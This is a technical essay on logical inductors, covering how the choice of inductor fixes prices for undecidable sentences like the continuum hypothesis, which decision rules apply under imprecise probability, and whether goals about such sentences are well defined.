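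The post proves this for any completion that no program can learn by guessing. To learn a completion this way, a program guesses each day whether a given sentence is true in it, and may revise its guess finitely many times before settling on the right answer. The proof covers true arithmetic, because a formula of arithmetic can define any set of sentences that a program can learn this way, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

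Suppose an inductor did give true arithmetic some positive probability c. If we join the true sentences one by one with "and", the growing conjunction excludes more of the other completions, and its probability falls towards c. Eventually we reach a conjunction A with probability below 2c, so true arithmetic accounts for more than half of A's probability. Given A, every true sentence therefore has a probability above 1/2 and every false sentence has a probability below 1/2.

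A program could use this to learn arithmetical truth. To guess whether a sentence ψ is true, it would compare the day-n price of "A and ψ" with half the day-n price of A. These two numbers have different limits, so after some day the comparison would always give the right answer. Tarski's theorem rules out such a program, so the probability of true arithmetic must be 0.

A probability distribution that is certain of true arithmetic gives it probability 1, and every inductor's limit gives it probability 0, which is the largest possible difference. The limits are therefore not dense under strong convergence, which requires probabilities to converge on every measurable set of completions, including sets that no finite list of sentences can describe. They are also not dense under total variation distance, which is stricter.

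This failure doesn't protect an agent from the builder's choices if its utility depends on φ, or on any finite number of sentences, because weak convergence covers those cases. It matters only for goals that depend on infinitely many sentences together. For example, an agent that gains 10 if the completion is exactly true arithmetic, and loses 5 otherwise, will value acting at −5 whichever inductor over PA the builder chooses.

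## Which decisions come out the same under every logical inductor?

An action is best in the limit under every logical inductor only if it is at least as good as each alternative whether the undecidable sentence is true or false. This follows quickly from the density theorem, which says that for any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, one can build a logical inductor whose limiting price for the sentence is that fraction.

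Suppose an action's utility exceeds a rival's by s if φ is true and by t if φ is false, where s and t may be negative. If neither action affects φ, then at a limiting price of p the action leads its rival by

p × s + (1 − p) × t.

If neither s nor t is negative, the lead is never negative, whatever the price. If s is negative, the lead is negative at every price close enough to 1, and some inductor has such a price. If t is negative, the same holds for prices close enough to 0.

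In the running decision, acting beats abstaining by 10 if φ is true and does worse by 5 if φ is false, so the choice depends on the inductor. The same holds for any other amounts, as long as acting can both gain and lose. If acting gained a million when φ is true and lost 1 when φ is false, the break-even price would be just under one in a million, and some inductors have a lower price. But if acting gained 10 when φ is true and 1 when φ is false, the agent would act whichever inductor it used.

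Non-dogmatism matters when two actions are equally good in one of the cases. Suppose acting gains 10 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. Every inductor's limiting price p for φ is above 0, so acting has a limiting value of 10p and the agent eventually acts. Under a probability distribution that gave φ a probability of 0, acting and abstaining would be equally good.

This agreement disappears if acting carries any risk of loss. If acting loses 0.01 when φ is false, the break-even price is about 0.001, and an agent abstains if its inductor's limiting price for φ is below that. A large enough gain would outweigh the possible loss for any one inductor, but no gain is large enough for all of them, because their limiting prices have no common lower bound above 0.

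### An option that no inductor recommends

An option can be wrong under every logical inductor even when the right option depends on the inductor. Suppose the agent chooses between three options. A pays 10 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, B pays 10 if φ is false and 0 if it is true, and C pays 4 either way. Neither A nor B dominates C, since C pays more than A if φ is false and more than B if φ is true.

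At a price of p, A is worth 10p, B is worth 10(1 − p), and C is worth 4. The values of A and B add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5, and an agent never chooses C, whichever logical inductor sets the price. C is better than A at prices below 0.4 and better than B at prices above 0.6, but it is never better than both.

This holds on every day as well as in the limit, because the agent uses 1 − Pₙ(φ) as the probability that φ is false. An agent that used the price of not-φ instead could choose C on an early day when φ and not-φ were both priced below 0.4.

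If C pays 6, it is the best choice under some inductors. C is at least as good as A at prices up to 0.6 and at least as good as B at prices of 0.4 or more, so it is best from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent takes B if its price settles at 0.2, C if it settles at 0.5, and A if it settles at 0.8.

Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected utility of 5 whether or not φ is true, so a C that pays 4 is never the best option. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003). Here, it implies that if one of finitely many options is not best at any price strictly between 0 and 1, then some random mixture of the others is better at every such price.

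The theorem covers every price between 0 and 1, but inductors have only countably many limiting prices. The prices that no inductor converges to don't matter if all the utilities are rational. The prices at which an option is best then form an interval with rational endpoints, so if that interval includes any price strictly between 0 and 1, it includes one that an inductor can be built to converge to.

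### Decisions that depend on several sentences

If utility depends on several sentences, only the combinations of truth values consistent with the theory matter. By limit coherence, every inductor gives the other combinations a limiting probability of 0. By the density theorem, one can build an inductor that puts almost all of its limiting probability on any one consistent combination. So an action is best under every inductor exactly when it is at least as good as each alternative in every consistent combination.

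For example, suppose an action pays 3 for each of two sentences that is true, and the alternative pays 4 for certain. If the sentences are the continuum hypothesis and a rival claim that ZFC proves incompatible with it, their limiting prices add up to at most 1. The action is then worth at most 3, so the sure 4 is better under every logical inductor over ZFC.

If the rival claim is replaced with the bare symbol *b*, ZFC allows both sentences to be true, in which case the action yields 6. The action's value is 3 times the sum of the two prices, so it is better than the sure 4 when the prices add up to more than 4/3. It is worth 4.8 under an inductor that prices both sentences at 0.8, so the agent should take it, but only 3 under one that prices both at 0.5, so the agent should take the sure 4.

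Inductors agree on the decision only if the theory *proves* that the sentences are exclusive. Suppose the two sentences are "PA is inconsistent" and *b*. If PA is consistent, at most one of them is true, so the action yields at most 3. But PA can't prove that they are exclusive, and some inductors over PA price both at 0.8, which favors the action. An inductor over ZFC gives "PA is inconsistent" a limiting price of 0, which favors the sure 4.

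Inductors can also rank two bets the same way while pricing them differently. Suppose one bet pays 10 if PA is consistent and another pays 10 if ZFC is consistent. PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, then PA is too, which means the bet on PA never pays less. If ZFC is consistent, PA can't rule out the case where PA is consistent and ZFC is not, because then ZFC, which proves that PA is consistent, would prove its own consistency. Non-dogmatism gives this case a positive probability, so every inductor over PA eventually values the bet on PA strictly more.

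These results concern limiting prices. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could be coherent in the limit and still price two mutually exclusive claims at 100 per cent each until it could evaluate them. An agent with such prices would assign a value of 6 to the action that pays 3 for each true sentence. Logical inductors learn to respect such relationships in efficiently generated lists of sentences, but their early prices for any one pair can still be incoherent.

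### Choosing with all the prices at once

A builder with no reason to prefer one inductor could have the agent consider the limiting prices of all of them. Isaac Levi argues that rational agents often should treat more than one probability function as permissible. The theory of imprecise probability follows this idea and represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions. For a single undecidable sentence, the set here would include every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Some of these are not the limiting price of any inductor, but including them makes no difference to the examples below.

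The agent can't in general tell which sentences are undecidable, so it can't use the whole range of prices for those sentences alone. If it used the whole range for every sentence not yet proved or refuted, it would also discard the inductor's well-founded price of 10 per cent for the claim that an unknown digit of π has a particular value.

Suppose, though, that the agent knows φ is undecidable. Three rules for choosing with a set of probabilities have prominent defenders:

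- *E-admissibility*, which Levi formulated, permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set.
- *Maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley endorses, permits an option unless a single rival has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set.
- *Maximin expected utility*, also known as Γ-maximin, scores each option by the lowest expected utility that it has or approaches within the set, and requires the option with the highest score.

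In the running decision, the expected utility of acting ranges from just above −5 to just below 10, depending on the price. Acting is best at some prices and abstaining at others, so E-admissibility permits both. Troffaes (2007) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that maximality always agrees with E-admissibility when there are only two options, so maximality permits both too. He also shows that under complete ignorance, maximin expected utility reduces to comparing worst cases. The worst case is −5 for acting and 0 for abstaining, so maximin requires the agent to abstain.

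The rules differ more sharply over A, B and C:

| Rule | Act or abstain | A, B, or C paying 4 | A, B, or C paying 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Either | A or B | Any of the three |
| Maximality | Either | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| Maximin expected utility | Abstain | C | C |

When C pays 4, E-admissibility excludes C because it isn't the best option at any price. Maximality permits C because neither A nor B is better at every price. Maximin requires C because A and B could each pay 0. Schervish and colleagues use the same example, with payoffs divided by ten, and get the same verdicts for probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75. The three rules can therefore disagree even when the range is narrower than it is for an undecidable sentence.

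E-admissibility permits exactly the options that are best under some inductor's limiting price. Maximality and maximin can both lead an agent to choose C when it pays 4, even though C is then not best under any inductor's limiting price. Levi defends E-admissibility against both rules, and says that maximin's supporters require what maximality's supporters only allow.

Part of this disagreement disappears if the agent can toss a coin to choose between A and B. The toss is worth 5 at every price, so maximality no longer permits a C that pays 4, and maximin requires the toss instead of C. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options whenever the agent can choose any random mixture of its options. He suggests that an option maximality permits should perhaps not count as optimal if a mixture beats it.

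E-admissibility permits a C that pays 4 when either A or B is the only alternative, but not when both are available. This would be inconsistent for an agent with a single price. C drops out when both are available because at any price where it beats one of them, the other beats it. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends this kind of dependence on the available options, arguing that choices meant to be robust under different probabilities can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

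### Indecision and caution

E-admissibility and maximality don't settle whether the agent should act in the running decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) attributes to Williamson the objection that incomparable options lead to paralysis. It replies that sets of probabilities are meant to represent cases where an agent has no basis for comparing its options.

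Having no basis for comparing two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the agent were indifferent between acting and abstaining, raising the utility of abstaining from 0 to 0.1 would make it prefer to abstain. Here the increase only moves the break-even price from 0.333 to 0.34, and E-admissibility still permits both options.

The agent still has to choose among the E-admissible options. Levi's theory has further steps for this, one of which can be a comparison of how secure those options are. If the agent compares their worst cases, it abstains in the running decision and takes C when C pays 6. When C pays 4, E-admissibility has already excluded it, and the remaining options, A and B, have the same worst case, so the agent needs another way to choose between them.

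An agent that used the midpoint of the range as its probability would also avoid indecision, but it could accept bets that together guarantee a loss. It would assign 1/2 to every undecidable sentence, including each of the three exclusive cases for the continuum hypothesis (it is true, its rival is true, or neither is). It would therefore pay 45 cents for a $1 share of each, spending $1.35 to receive exactly $1. Schervish and colleagues prove that an agent following E-admissibility, maximality or maximin cannot suffer a sure loss from finitely many bets if its rule requires it to prefer each bet to not betting.

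Maximin avoids indecision in the running decision, but it is very cautious. If acting gained a million when φ is true and lost 0.01 when φ is false, maximin would still require the agent to abstain. If acting lost nothing when φ is false, its score would be 0, the same as for abstaining, even though acting has a higher expected value under every inductor. Schervish and colleagues identify the general problem that maximin doesn't distinguish a range that excludes its endpoints from one that includes them. Troffaes avoids this particular tie by removing dominated options before applying any of the rules. He considers maximin appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution.

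A narrower range would make maximin less cautious. With prices from 0.4 to 0.75, the lowest value of acting is 15 × 0.4 − 5 = 1, so the agent would act. But the agent can't rely on evidence to narrow the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes this problem, called belief inertia, for agents that start with every probability from 0 to 1.

The same thing happens with inductors. Suppose an agent over ZFC learns that ZFC is consistent, which doesn't settle the continuum hypothesis. Someone building an inductor can choose the probabilities of all four combinations of truth values for the two sentences, so the probability of the hypothesis given the consistency of ZFC can still be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. Only information that settles the hypothesis would change that range. Walley accepts this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and notes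 that slightly narrower starting ranges can lead to reasonable conclusions. Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. On either view, the agent would need grounds for excluding some inductors from the start.

### Refusing a guaranteed gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects that an agent with a range of probabilities can turn down free money. Someone offers the agent two bets on φ, one immediately after the other. The first loses 10 if φ is true and wins 15 if φ is false. The second swaps these payoffs. The agent knows in advance that it will receive both offers and that its beliefs about φ won't change in between. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of 5.

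At a price of p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p and the second 25p − 10. An agent with a fixed price always accepts at least one, because it refuses the first only at prices of 0.6 or more and the second only at prices of 0.4 or less. An agent that uses a logical inductor's prices could refuse both if the price fell from 0.61 to 0.39 between the offers. But the price converges, so this can happen only finitely many times if someone repeats the pair of offers on later days.

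With the full range of prices, E-admissibility and maximality both permit the agent to refuse the first bet because φ's price might be 0.9, and then to refuse the second because φ's price might be 0.1. Maximin requires refusing both if the agent considers each bet separately, because each could lose 10. Elga considers refusing both irrational, since accepting both leaves the agent 5 better off whether or not φ is true.

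If the agent chose a complete plan before the first offer, none of the rules would recommend refusing both bets. The difficulty is making the agent keep to its plan. Suppose it refuses the first bet while planning to accept the second. Elga compares it with an agent that has the same beliefs but is offered only the second bet. If both care only about money, accepting that bet has the same consequences for each, so he argues that rationality can't require one to accept while permitting the other to refuse. He makes a similar objection to a rule that condemns the sequence of two refusals but neither refusal by itself.

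The agent could also narrow its range as it acts. By refusing the first bet, it would discard all prices below 0.6 and would then have to accept the second. Elga objects that this changes the agent's opinion of φ without any new evidence. The objection is weaker if the range reflects only the choice of inductor, since the agent could commit to ignoring some inductors without claiming to have learned anything about φ. But which inductors it kept would then depend on which bet came first.

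Levi accepts that an agent may refuse both bets. Elga reports that Levi thinks a rational agent need not use the same probability in both decisions, and that requiring this would make its judgments too rigid over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article discusses work by Bradley and Steele, who also defend rules that permit refusing both. The article adds that people who must choose between goods they can't compare face similar problems with sequences of choices. It concludes that even the lack of a good decision rule would not show that sets of probabilities are a bad model of belief.

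Elga originally argued that no satisfactory rule for deciding with a range of probabilities prohibits refusing both bets. According to the same article, Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, pointed out a kind of rule that does, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele reply that this kind of rule gives counterintuitive results in other problems.

Looking ahead changes what maximin recommends here. If the agent has accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees a total of 5, while refusing it risks a loss of 10, so it accepts. If it has refused the first, it will refuse the second too and end up with 0. An agent that foresees this accepts both bets. It would still abstain in the running decision, however much it stood to gain.

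Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities, but he does not claim that only one set of them is permissible on given evidence. If he is right, his argument gives the builder a reason to use one inductor rather than the whole range, but no reason to choose an inductor that prices φ at 0.2 over one that prices it at 0.8.

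## Can averaging or a standard choice of inductor remove the arbitrariness?

A builder with no reason to prefer one inductor could average several. If two inductors have limiting prices of 0.2 and 0.8 for φ, an equal average gives 0.5, and the agent in the running decision acts. Other proposals set one standard price, for example by treating all open cases alike or favouring simple sentences. Most of these proposals need a further choice, and different choices can again lead to opposite actions.

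### Averaging

An average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process may not be a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample that uses one self-referential sentence for each day. The nth sentence is true exactly when the first inductor prices it below 50 cents on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's prices for such sentences about itself tend to 50 cents. Traders could profit by buying the sentence if its price were clearly lower, since it would then be true, and by selling it if the price were clearly higher, since it would then be false.

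Anyone with enough time can compute the first inductor's price and see whether the sentence is true. The builder therefore gives the second inductor a larger class of traders, with enough time for this computation. The class still includes every polynomial-time trader, so the second inductor is also a logical inductor. Its day-n price for the nth sentence tends to $1 if the sentence is true and $0 if it is false.

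The average of the two prices is then close to 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. A fast trader can exploit this without computing anything difficult. It buys a share when the price is near 75 cents or sells one when it is near 25, waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence, and repeats. It gains about 25 cents each time and never has more than one bet open, so the average is not a logical inductor.

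The two inductors in this example differ greatly in strength. A commenter asks whether averaging would work if the traders in each inductor could see the other's prices, but nobody in the discussion answers.

The counterexample uses only decidable sentences. For a fixed undecidable φ, the averaged price still converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and the averaged limits are still coherent. Another comment is about whether the set of limits is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two inductors' limits is itself the limit of some inductor. According to a reply to *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, it can't be, because two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages and there are only countably many inductors. The reply doesn't settle the case of rational or computable weights. We don't need the answer for a decision about φ alone, because a builder who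 wants a limiting price of 0.5 can add Vice, the trader with a target price, and get an actual inductor with that limit.

The greater difficulty is choosing the weights. If the inductor with a limit of 0.2 has weight w and the one with a limit of 0.8 has weight 1 − w, the average is 0.8 − 0.6w. The agent acts if w is below 7/9 and abstains if it is above. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the result still depends on which inductors are on the list. Adding two more inductors with limits of 0.1 lowers the equally weighted average from 0.5 to 0.3, so the agent abstains.

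An average over all inductors must give some more weight than others, because there are infinitely many inductors and the weights must add up to 1. If the one with a limit of 0.2 has 99 per cent of the weight, the average is between 0.198 and 0.208, however the builder divides the rest. If the one with a limit of 0.8 has 99 per cent, the average is between 0.792 and 0.802.

### Using the limiting prices from the start

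No program can compute all of an inductor's limiting prices, because such a program would provide a test for provability. Even if someone supplied them to an agent to use in place of the daily prices, they would not satisfy the logical induction criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that prices that never change cannot satisfy it.

The proof is simplest with a sequence of bare symbols like *b*. Ten such symbols have 1,024 possible patterns of true and false, exactly one of which holds. The prices of these patterns must add up to $1, or a trader could exploit the incoherence. So at least one pattern costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar.

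A trader goes through the patterns of one symbol, then two, then three, and so on. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends $1 on the next pattern. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never has more than $1 at risk. When it reaches the cheapest pattern of ten symbols, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, each worth $1 if that pattern holds. With twenty symbols, it buys over a million shares. The trader's possible gain has no limit, so it exploits the market. Against an ordinary inductor, the price of a pattern may fall before the trader sells, so it can't count on getting its dollar back.

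The post also suggests building the patterns from statements about consistency, which would extend the proof to theories without bare symbols. A commenter notes that some of those patterns are impossible, because the consistency of a stronger theory implies the consistency of a weaker one, and suggests self-referential sentences instead.

The post concludes that the criterion may be too strong, and proposes two weaker definitions of exploitation. The first requires the trader's gains to be unbounded on a set of completions with positive probability. The second requires its net worth to tend to infinity. The trader above would not meet the second definition, because even in its best case it is usually down $1, and its net worth spikes only briefly.

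The commenter sketches an argument that constant prices fail under the second definition too. A trader can spend 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of a dollar on longer and longer conjunctions, choosing each conjunction so that the money spent on it buys at least one share. If all the conjunctions are true, the trader's net worth tends to infinity.

Eisenstat and others have since worked on an unpublished, weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. A weaker criterion can't reduce the builder's freedom, because every inductor that satisfies the original criterion, including those with limits of 0.2 and 0.8 for φ, also satisfies the weaker one.

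The result about constant prices does not stop an agent from using a limiting price for one decision, because the exploiting trader needs infinitely many sentences whose prices approach zero, while the agent needs only the price of φ. At a constant price of 0.2, a trader who buys φ can gain at most $4 per dollar at risk, as calculated earlier. Limiting prices are coherent, so no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. An agent that knows its inductor's limit is 0.2 can use that price, but an agent with another inductor is equally justified in using 0.8.

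### Treating all cases alike

Pricing every undecidable sentence at 1/2 is incoherent, as the three exclusive cases for the continuum hypothesis showed. The builder could instead list the possible cases and divide the probability equally between them, but the price of φ would then depend on which list the builder chose.

In *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2019) illustrates this with an example adapted from Keynes. If we know only that someone is from Australasia, we might give equal probabilities to "New Zealander" and "not a New Zealander", or to "North Island New Zealander", "South Island New Zealander" and "not a New Zealander". The probability of "not a New Zealander" is 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

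The continuum hypothesis has the same problem. ZFC allows the set of real numbers to have the first infinite size above that of the natural numbers, as the hypothesis says, but also the second, the third, and many others. The running decision comes out differently for three natural lists:

| Equally likely cases | Price of the hypothesis | Value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First size; any other | 1/2 | 2.5 | Act |
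| First; second; any other | 1/3 | 0 | Either |
| First; second; third; any other | 1/4 | −1.25 | Abstain |

The builder can keep adding sizes to the list, which makes the price as low as they like.

### Favouring simple sentences

Another approach is to use a distribution over completions that gives simpler sentences more weight. Abram Demski's 2012 algorithm approximates one by drawing sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeping each one that is consistent with the theory and the sentences already kept. But the length of a sentence depends on the language. If the builder adds a one-character name for φ, φ is more likely to come up early. Adding one for not-φ instead makes not-φ more likely to come up early.

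*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) gives a construction that makes this freedom easy to see. List all the sentences that can be true and, for each one, choose a structure in which it is true. The structure for the ith sentence gets a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first three get 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. Every sentence that can be true therefore has a positive probability.

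Suppose we apply this construction to the sentences consistent with ZFC. The first three structures have a total probability of 3/4. If the first three sentences all imply the continuum hypothesis, its probability is at least 3/4 and the agent acts. If they all imply its negation, the probability of the hypothesis is at most 1/4 and the agent abstains. Even with the order of the sentences fixed, the builder can choose the structures for all the sentences that imply neither the hypothesis nor its negation.

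Hutter and colleagues also describe all coherent distributions with a tree. We go through the sentences one by one and divide the probability of each combination of truth values so far between the case where the next sentence is true and the case where it is false. If both cases are possible, any division is allowed. Of the distributions that fit an agent's knowledge, they suggest choosing the one closest to a starting distribution, as measured by relative entropy. If there is no knowledge to add, this is the starting distribution itself, which the builder still has to choose.

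One condition they discuss, named after Gaifman, does determine the price of "PA is consistent". It requires the probability that every number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. As we saw earlier, PA proves for each particular length that no proof of that length reaches a contradiction. Each of these finite cases therefore has probability 1, so "PA is consistent" would too.

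But this contradicts non-dogmatism, so no inductor over PA can satisfy the condition in the limit. Hutter and colleagues note the same conflict between the condition and the requirement that every sentence that can be true has positive probability. Over PA, the condition puts all the probability on true arithmetic, and no program's guesses can converge to true arithmetic, by the earlier argument from Tarski's theorem. The condition also doesn't constrain *b*. Requiring the ordinary natural numbers doesn't settle the continuum hypothesis either, because Cohen's method can change whether the hypothesis holds without adding any natural numbers.

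### How much can the choice of machine affect an agent?

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study a similar problem for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined. AIXI considers every environment that a program can simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and maximises its expected reward. A program's length depends on the universal machine, the general-purpose computer that runs it.

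This dependence is limited for prediction. When the simplicity prior predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. No similar limit holds for AIXI's actions. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, some universal machine makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a chosen threshold.

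The proof constructs an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy and gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the machine gives this environment ten times the weight of an ordinary simplicity prior. Deviating is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. While it does, this environment and the normal one make the same predictions, so AIXI's experience never changes their relative weights. If the policy is to predict only every third bit correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

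Leike and Hutter consider ways to exclude such machines. Müller looked for a natural weighting of universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but proved that the distribution he wanted doesn't exist. The builder could also require that the machine and some reference machine simulate each other with short programs, but would then have to choose the reference machine.

AIXI could at least test the threat it faces. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can reduce the harm from a bad prior, although Leike and Hutter warn that exploration may require actions that the agent expects to have very bad results. With an undecidable sentence, no action reveals whether the utility was +10 or −5, so exploration can't correct a price that came from the builder's choice of machine.

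### Adding an axiom

The builder can also remove the uncertainty by adding φ or its negation to the theory. Conditioning the existing inductor on φ gives a logical inductor over the theory plus φ, so the builder does not need a new one. The builder can also add an infinite list of axioms, one each day, if a program can generate the list efficiently and the axioms are consistent with the theory.

If the builder adds φ as an axiom, the agent eventually values acting at 10, and if the builder adds not-φ, at −5. Either way, the agent's goal is settled, since its utility no longer depends on anything the theory leaves open. But the original goal was to gain 10 if φ was true and lose 5 if it was false. The builder has decided which of these applies, so two builders who add opposite axioms still get opposite actions.

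An added axiom also leaves other prices dependent on the inductor. The first of the two earlier inductors over ZFC prices the continuum hypothesis at 0.3, its rival at 0.4 and "neither" at 0.3, while the second prices them at 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. If both builders add the negation of the hypothesis as an axiom, the rival's price becomes 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, in the first inductor and 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, in the second. An agent that acts only when the rival's price is above 0.8 will still abstain with the first inductor and act with the second. Adding more axioms can settle the rival too, but by Gödel's theorem each enlarged theory still has undecidable sentences, as long as it is consistent and a program can list its axioms.

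### Could deductive relations alone fix the price?

The proposals so far rely on weights, lists, languages, machines or axioms that the theory doesn't supply. Norton argues that any non-trivial system for measuring how strongly evidence supports a claim must also rely on outside judgements. In his terms, no such system is "complete", because the deductive relations between propositions don't determine every strength of support.

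His argument starts from symmetry. Suppose that exactly one of two basic possibilities, A and B, is true. They have the same deductive relations, so a complete system must give them equal support. If we split A into 99 more specific possibilities and leave B whole, a system that counts possibilities would give A 99 per cent. If we split B instead, it would give A 1 per cent. Deductive relations don't determine which way of splitting is better.

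Norton also requires the strength of support to converge as we split the possibilities ever more finely, and he adds a continuity condition. He proves that only trivial systems meet all these requirements. In these systems, every strength of support converges to the same value.

The theorem does not apply directly to logical inductors. Norton proves it only for finite collections of propositions, though he expects it to extend to infinite collections and richer logics. More importantly, an inductor's prices depend on the order of the traders and the order of the price search as well as on deductive relations. An inductor can therefore have non-trivial prices, but only because its builder chooses these orders, which the theory does not determine.

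We can reach a similar conclusion for undecidable sentences without Norton's stability and continuity conditions. If we treat sentences as the same when PA proves them equivalent, then for any two sentences undecidable in PA, some relabelling of the sentences preserves every deductive relation and replaces the first with the second. This follows from a standard fact about Boolean algebras, because by Gödel's theorem we can always split an undecidable sentence into two exclusive undecidable cases, and then split those again.

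If deductive relations alone fixed the prices, every undecidable sentence would have the same price. That price would have to be 1/2, because the prices of an undecidable sentence and its negation must add up to 1. But we can divide the possibilities into three exclusive undecidable cases, which would each need a price of 1/3. No coherent set of prices meets both requirements, and the same argument works for ZFC. Any standard choice of inductor must therefore give different prices to some sentences whose deductive relations have the same structure.

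Norton considers the reply that people can start with different probabilities and let evidence bring them together. For evidence E, Bayes's theorem gives

P(φ given E) / P(not-φ given E) = [P(E given φ) / P(E given not-φ)] × [P(φ) / P(not-φ)].

He objects that at any stage, a sufficiently extreme starting ratio can outweigh the evidence. The difficulty is worse for an undecidable sentence φ, because no number of theorems will change the starting ratio. If E is a theorem, it is true in every completion, so it has probability 1 given either φ or not-φ, and the evidence ratio is 1.

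Norton says the outside judgements should have inductive support of their own, so he doesn't conclude that every starting probability is equally good. Someone who accepts ZFC has a reason to give "PA is consistent" a price near 1, because ZFC proves it. If the continuum hypothesis has a truth value, an argument for a new axiom could provide such a reason for its price. No argument could favour 0.8 over 0.2 for *b*, because *b* has no meaning.

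## Is a goal about an undecidable sentence well defined?

A goal can be well defined in four senses:

- It has *truth conditions* if there is a fact about whether the agent has achieved it.
- It ranks actions *at a price* if it determines the better action once the agent has a probability for the sentence.
- It ranks actions *by rationality alone* if every rational agent with the goal would make the same choice, whatever its probability.
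- It is *open to evidence* if the agent could learn something that shows whether it achieved the goal.

In the running example, an agent that acts gains 10 if φ is true and loses 5 if φ is false. The table uses the inductor over PA for the first sentence and over ZFC for the other two.

| Sense | "PA is consistent" | Continuum hypothesis | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth conditions | Yes, if arithmetic is determinate | Disputed | No |
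| Ranks actions at a price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks actions by rationality alone | No | No | No |
| Open to evidence | Partly | Only through new axioms, if at all | No |

Given a price p, all three goals rank the actions, because acting is worth 15p − 5. If being rational means using a logical inductor over the given theory, rationality alone doesn't rank the actions under any of the goals, because inductors agree on an action only when it is at least as good as the alternative whether the sentence is true or false. "PA is consistent" is partly open to evidence, because a contradiction in PA would be a finite string that anyone could check. If there is no contradiction, no search will establish that, although a proof in ZFC will persuade someone who accepts ZFC.

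### Two agents with one utility function

In the running decision, one agent's inductor has a limiting price of 0.2 for φ, and the other's has a limiting price of 0.8. The first agent abstains and the second acts, but no theorem of their shared theory will ever decide φ.

The two agents arguably share a goal, since both would act if they learned that φ was true and abstain if they learned that it was false. Similarly, we would normally say that two travellers who want to catch the same train but disagree about the platform have the same goal and different beliefs.

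The case against starts from a short derivation. Take a third agent whose price for φ is 0.8, but for whom acting has a utility of 2.5 if φ is true and −20 if φ is false. It values acting at 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 20 = −2, exactly as the 0.2 agent does. The match extends to every other action. If an action is worth u to the 0.2 agent when φ is true and v when φ is false, then

0.2 × u + 0.8 × v = 0.8 × (u/4) + 0.2 × (4v).

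An agent with a price of 0.8 for φ will make the same choices as an agent with a price of 0.2 if its utilities are a quarter as large as the other agent's when φ is true and four times as large when φ is false. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell whether the 0.2 agent had an unusual belief or an unusual goal.

The same problem arises with the travellers, but we can check their other predictions. If one of them is right about eight platforms in ten when she claims to be 80 per cent sure, we have a reason to treat that number as her probability. An agent can't build up such a record on undecidable sentences. We could instead read its program and find one number labelled as a price and others as utilities, but these labels mark a real difference between belief and goal only if the price can be right or wrong about something.

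### Realism about arithmetic

Realists about arithmetic think there is a fact about whether PA is consistent. Wright (1994) describes the intuition behind their view. We seem to have a definite conception of the natural numbers before we learn any formal axioms, and this conception seems to give every sentence of arithmetic a truth value, including those the axioms leave open.

For a realist, the two agents share a goal, and one of them chose worse. If PA is consistent, the 0.8 agent gains 10 and the 0.2 agent gains nothing. The goal is definite, and only the agents' beliefs are arbitrary, because they depend on the design of the inductors.

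The mailing-list discussion *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"* quotes a puzzle that the philosopher Hartry Field raised for this view. Almost everyone thinks that "finite" has a determinate meaning. But our practice determines what we mean, our practice with the word seems to consist of the claims we accept, and those claims are also true of structures with non-standard numbers. The puzzle is sharper for an agent that uses an inductor over PA. The inductor's deductive process never rules out the non-standard completions, so it is unclear why the agent's utility should depend on ordinary proofs. We can answer that the agent's builder meant ordinary proofs, but then we need to explain how the builder managed to mean them.

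Field himself is reluctant to conclude that number theory is indeterminate. In a post titled *Simpson query*, he refers to his earlier explanation of how our use of "finite" could be determinate. The explanation relies on assumptions about the physical universe that he admits could be wrong. *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field* accepts the form of the argument but objects that it would not convince anyone who already doubted that "finitely many" was determinate.

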